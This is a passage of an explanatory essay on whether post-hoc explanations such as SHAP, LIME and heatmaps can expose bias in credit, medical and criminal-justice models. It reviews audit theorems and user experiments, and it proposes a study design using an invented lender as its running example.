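Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. They checked whether explanations could be used to tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

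In FinRegLab's tests on credit models, reasons chosen by SHAP did far better than random ones, but the task was different. Those tests matched or improved four inputs together, while Bilodeau and colleagues moved one input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP can pick out a useful set of reasons and still be a poor guide to the effect of a small change in one of them, so a contribution of zero does not show that a model ignores a suspected proxy.

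An auditor who can run the model has a more reliable method, which is to change the input and see what happens. Suppose the score can change by at most L for each unit of the input. The auditor tries n random values within a distance δ of the person's own value. If the input can move the score by at least ε within that range, the chance of noticing is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance of detection, and the test never raises a false alarm. Testing ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs to get a chance above 90%. For the invented lender's district, one extra run is enough.

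### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

Applicants who cannot run the model could still pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many letters this would take. It treats each explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model within some region around the person. An auditor receives the decision and explanation for each case in a random set, and estimates how often the rules fail to match the model within their regions.

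The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population inside the smallest region. The invented lender's anchor for rejected applicants covers 25% of people, so 1,000 letters would include 250 cases to check it against. Explanations of complex models may cover almost nobody. In an artificial example with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that a straight-line explanation for certain people either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With ten inputs, that limit is about one person in 20,000, so an auditor would need almost a million letters to expect 50 relevant cases. With 20 inputs, the limit is less than one person in a billion.

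Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never audit explanations. This is stronger than what their theorems show, because the theorems also show that auditing works when the regions the explanations cover are reasonably large. They accept that auditing can work for anchors on tables with few inputs. SHAP is outside their framework because its values do not define a region or a rule to check. For complex models, they think an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the full model or its training data.

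Passing such an audit would also show only that the explanations match the decisions, not that the decisions are unbiased.

### When the owner chooses the explanation

The discussion so far applies even if the owner is honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the owner often has a reason not to be helpful. Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation. A bank that has rejected an applicant knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest.

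The bank can get such an explanation without falsifying anything, because it chooses the method, the settings, the model and the reference population. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another kind of model that had made the same decision. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases.

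The invented lender could similarly hide or shrink the apparent role of district by limiting LIME to one input, giving a counterfactual about income, or using only group B as the comparison for SHAP. Each explanation would be accurate, but an outsider who saw only one would not know what the others contained. Researchers have also built models whose explanations conceal discrimination.

When inputs are correlated, the explanation can change even if nobody is trying to influence it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no method can produce a ranking of interchangeable inputs that always reflects the model, stays the same after retraining and avoids ties. In the paper's example, a lender retrains a credit model on the same data, and the most important input switches between income and the ratio of debt to income. The paper recommends averaging SHAP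 values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. An outsider cannot do this, and may not know that retraining would have changed the ranking.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the owner's explanations are "useless" to an examiner who can run the model, and that the examiner should instead test the decisions directly on data the examiner has chosen. That is fair for explanations the owner selected, but an examiner can also run explanation methods independently to decide which inputs to test first, as in the FinRegLab study.

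### Can post-hoc methods never certify fairness?

Popoola and Sheppard make the strongest claim, that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Their proof assumes that the explanation method has access only to the model's outputs for the inputs it tests. It also assumes that a model could answer an auditor's queries exactly as a fair model would, while treating real applicants unfairly. The method would then produce the same explanations for both models, so the auditor could not tell the models apart.

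The proof does not quite fit the paper's definition of fairness, which compares only the explanations that different groups receive. Under that definition, two models with the same explanation for every person are either both fair or both unfair. The argument does support a slightly different and probably more important claim, that explanations based only on such queries cannot certify that the model itself treats groups alike.

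Even that claim depends on the assumptions. The proof no longer applies if an auditor has the full model and can examine how it works and run it on real applications, provided the organisation really uses the model it handed over. Popoola and Sheppard accept that this access gives stronger guarantees but argue that auditors would still need causal assumptions, because each person is observed in only one group. Auditors would need them only for some questions. They would need a causal model to find out where an applicant would have lived as a member of the other group, but the lending model is enough to find out what happens if the invented lender changes only the group on a file.

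Restricting the kind of model can also be enough. If the lender's decisions can depend only on income and district, an auditor can try all four combinations and see every way the model could treat real applicants differently. Popoola and Sheppard themselves say that scorecards and similar models can meet four of their five requirements for fair explanations. But someone with access to the model has to confirm that the restriction holds.

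Direct tests of outcomes also avoid the problem, because they use the decisions that real applicants received. With complete records for the 1,000 applicants, a regulator could establish the invented lender's 30-point gap however the model responds to queries, though this would not verify the reasoning behind the decisions.

Incomplete records are less useful. A journalist who collected all 250 of the lender's rejection letters and learned each person's group would find that 80% went to people in group B. To calculate the gap in approval rates, the journalist would also need to know how many people in each group applied, which the letters don't include.

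## Whether people notice bias when shown an explanation

Even if an explanation contains evidence of a bias, a reader still has to notice it and act on it. In experiments, researchers may test whether readers understand a system, ask how much they trust it, ask whether they consider it fair, or check whether they make better decisions with the explanation than without it. Only better decisions show that an explanation protected anyone. The invented lender's letter about steady income could be easy to understand, inspire trust and seem fair without reducing the 30-point gap.

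### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

The largest medical experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), measured the decisions of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

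The clinicians diagnosed two patients without AI. They then diagnosed six more using a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three of them and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to also see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

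| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions and heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

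The researchers had tried to make the models' bias obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

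The accuracy figures do not show whether each clinician overlooked the highlighted bones or saw them and trusted the prediction anyway. A heatmap shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction, so clinicians had to work out that highlighted bones meant the model was relying on the patient's age. The experiment was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful or more rushed with real patients.

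### Global and local explanations of the same model

In *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), 160 American crowd workers judged the fairness of a simple model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model was trained on the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute. Half the workers saw predictions from a version that was trained on the raw data and counted being Black against a defendant. The other half saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had altered to remove most of this effect.

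Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, the fairness of predictions about six defendants, with one of four kinds of explanation. Two kinds were global, giving either the weight of each input or the share of people in each category who had the predicted outcome. The other two were local, giving either a counterfactual or the outcomes of similar past cases. Two of the defendants were borderline cases, chosen because changing their race could reverse the prediction.

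Participants rated the model trained on raw data as less fair, and gave lower ratings to the borderline cases. Local explanations made the drop for those cases larger, especially counterfactuals showing that a different race would have changed the prediction. The advantage of local over global explanations is less certain than the paper's summary suggests, because only one of the four comparisons between a local and a global kind, counterfactuals against weights, was significant at the 5% level.

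Participants' ratings also depended on their views about using race. About a third considered it fair or neutral to use race in such predictions, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair, though they may have noticed that it used race. Researchers who ask only whether a system is fair would count these participants as having missed the bias, so they should also ask what the system does.

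The counterfactuals worked by naming race, which a counterfactual about the invented lender's district would not do.

### Same recommendations, different explanations

A low fairness rating does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people recruited online to decide whether each of 14 short biographies described a professor or a teacher, and showed them an AI recommendation for each one. Eight recommendations were right, and the other six followed gender stereotypes, wrongly labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

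The researchers built two models that gave identical recommendations for all 14 people. One relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "phd", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". One group of participants saw the first model's important words highlighted, another saw the second model's, and a third saw no explanation.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
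|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of participants' decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating, 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57.1%. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that participants who saw gendered words became suspicious and were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI than those who saw job-related words. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overruled 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But they overruled both correct and wrong recommendations more often.

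This suspicion still made errors more equal between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlighting cut that gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, partly because participants mistook more men professors for teachers. They also mistook fewer women professors for teachers, although the explanations had not helped them tell who was a professor.

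Job-related highlighting widened the gap, which is more worrying because the recommendations were just as stereotyped but the explanations gave people no reason to doubt them.

### A protected attribute and its proxy

Evaluators often look for bias by checking whether an explanation gives much weight to a protected attribute. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, for example, treats disproportionately high importance for race or gender as a possible sign of bias. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond when the explanation shows a proxy for that attribute instead.

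They showed 350 people real loan requests from the lending website Prosper, and asked them to predict whether each borrower would repay on time. The researchers had added an invented gender or university to each request, and trained models that were biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed. Compared with people who saw no chart, their answers differed as follows:

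| Measure | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, 1 to 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women predicted to repay on time | −13 points | −7 points |
| Women's rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

The chart helped people notice the bias only when it named gender. Whether or not it named gender, the chart made their decisions less favourable to women. Even people who had recognised the bias tended to follow it. Some participants used the chart as a reason to agree with the AI. One wrote of a women's college graduate, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

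The gain in accuracy is misleading because the researchers designed the data to imitate biased historical records. They assigned genders so that women repaid on time less often, so people who copied the model's bias matched the records better. Checking accuracy in an experiment can protect people from bias only if the records used to measure accuracy are sound.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule. Some participants in the university groups also learned how strongly each university was associated with women. Among those who had the chart, receiving both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised the ratio of women's rate to men's by 0.16. Without the chart, the same facts lowered the fairness rating but did not significantly change the ratio.

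People who had the chart and both facts did not treat women significantly better than people who had neither, so this is not clear evidence for combining explanations with facts about the groups. The facts mostly undid the harm the chart had done. Everyone received at least one of the facts, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

For the invented lender, the results support telling loan officers that 80% of applicants outside district 1 belong to group B, at least if the officers also see feature attributions. Showing the attributions alone could make matters worse, and the effect may last after the explanations stop. Goyal and colleagues cite a rental housing experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped seeing the AI's predictions.

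### Explanations that discourage appeals

People affected by a decision can protect themselves by appealing, and explanations may make them less likely to do so. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

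| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling of being respected. An explanation that prevents an appeal saves everyone time if the ruling is sound, but leaves the bias in place if the ruling is biased. The reported results do not compare sound rulings with biased ones, so they cannot show which kind people chose not to appeal. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* bases litigants' right to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision, which is hard to reconcile with treating fewer appeals as a success.

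What people say about an imagined ruling may also differ from what they would do after a real one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI had affected the people whose cases it helped decide in the UK justice system.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Some experiments are more encouraging. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but the researchers tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts understood and trusted a system more with counterfactual images than with two kinds of attribution. In another experiment it describes, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions,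 and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, though the last increase was not significant.

Better accuracy with a good model doesn't show that people would catch a bad one. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time on their own, and an explanation persuades them to follow the AI in 70% of cases instead of 50%, regardless of whether it is right:

| AI's accuracy | Readers' accuracy when they follow it half the time | When they follow it 70% of the time |
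|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 56% |

If explanations simply persuade people to follow an AI's advice, they will improve decisions when the model is good and worsen them when it is bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the doubt that this may have happened in earlier studies where explanations improved performance. Explanations should lead people to rely on the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong, but experiments have generally failed to confirm that they do, according to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023).

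### How to test whether readers detect bias

A better test would use the people who will actually receive the explanations, show them both biased and unbiased systems, and score their answers against the truth. Goyal and colleagues planted a proxy but had no fair model for comparison. Researchers could test the invented lender against the fair savings lender. They would randomly assign loan officers to one of the two lenders, with or without explanations, and ask whether the system disadvantages a group. Suppose they got these answers:

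| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who flag the district lender (hits) | 20% | 60% |
| Officers who flag the savings lender (false alarms) | 10% | 50% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |

A study of the district lender alone would report that explanations had tripled detection. In fact, the officers had become more suspicious of both lenders and no better at telling them apart. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the benefit of the explanations is

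(H − F with explanations) − (H − F without explanations)

which here is zero. Measuring this takes many readers. With 100 officers in each of the four groups, the 95% interval could be as wide as 20 points either side of the estimate, and halving that would take 400 in each.

Asking readers about discrimination prompts them to look for it, so researchers should first let them work through some cases and report anything that seems wrong. Researchers could then ask which groups the system disadvantages and, separately, whether readers consider that unfair.

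The officers should also make final decisions, because someone can notice a bias and still follow it. The gap in approval rates after their review is not enough to judge these decisions, because it can shrink without anyone noticing the bias. If officers overturned a fifth of the district lender's rejections at random, approvals would rise to 92% in A and 68% in B, and the gap would shrink from 30 to 24 points. Researchers therefore need to know which rejections were wrong. They could decide in advance, independently of group, which of the invented applicants would repay, and then check whether officers overturned the right rejections.

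Medical researchers already use parts of this design. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients and received a mix of safe and unsafe AI recommendations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test with ten cases in which doctors unknowingly received explanations with shuffled reasons. A lender could add shuffled explanations too. If officers made the same decisions with shuffled and real explanations, they would probably be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

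Studies of rejected applicants should measure whether they contest the result. A useful explanation letter would lead more wrongly rejected applicants to appeal without encouraging appeals from those correctly rejected, so researchers would have to count appeals separately for the two groups.
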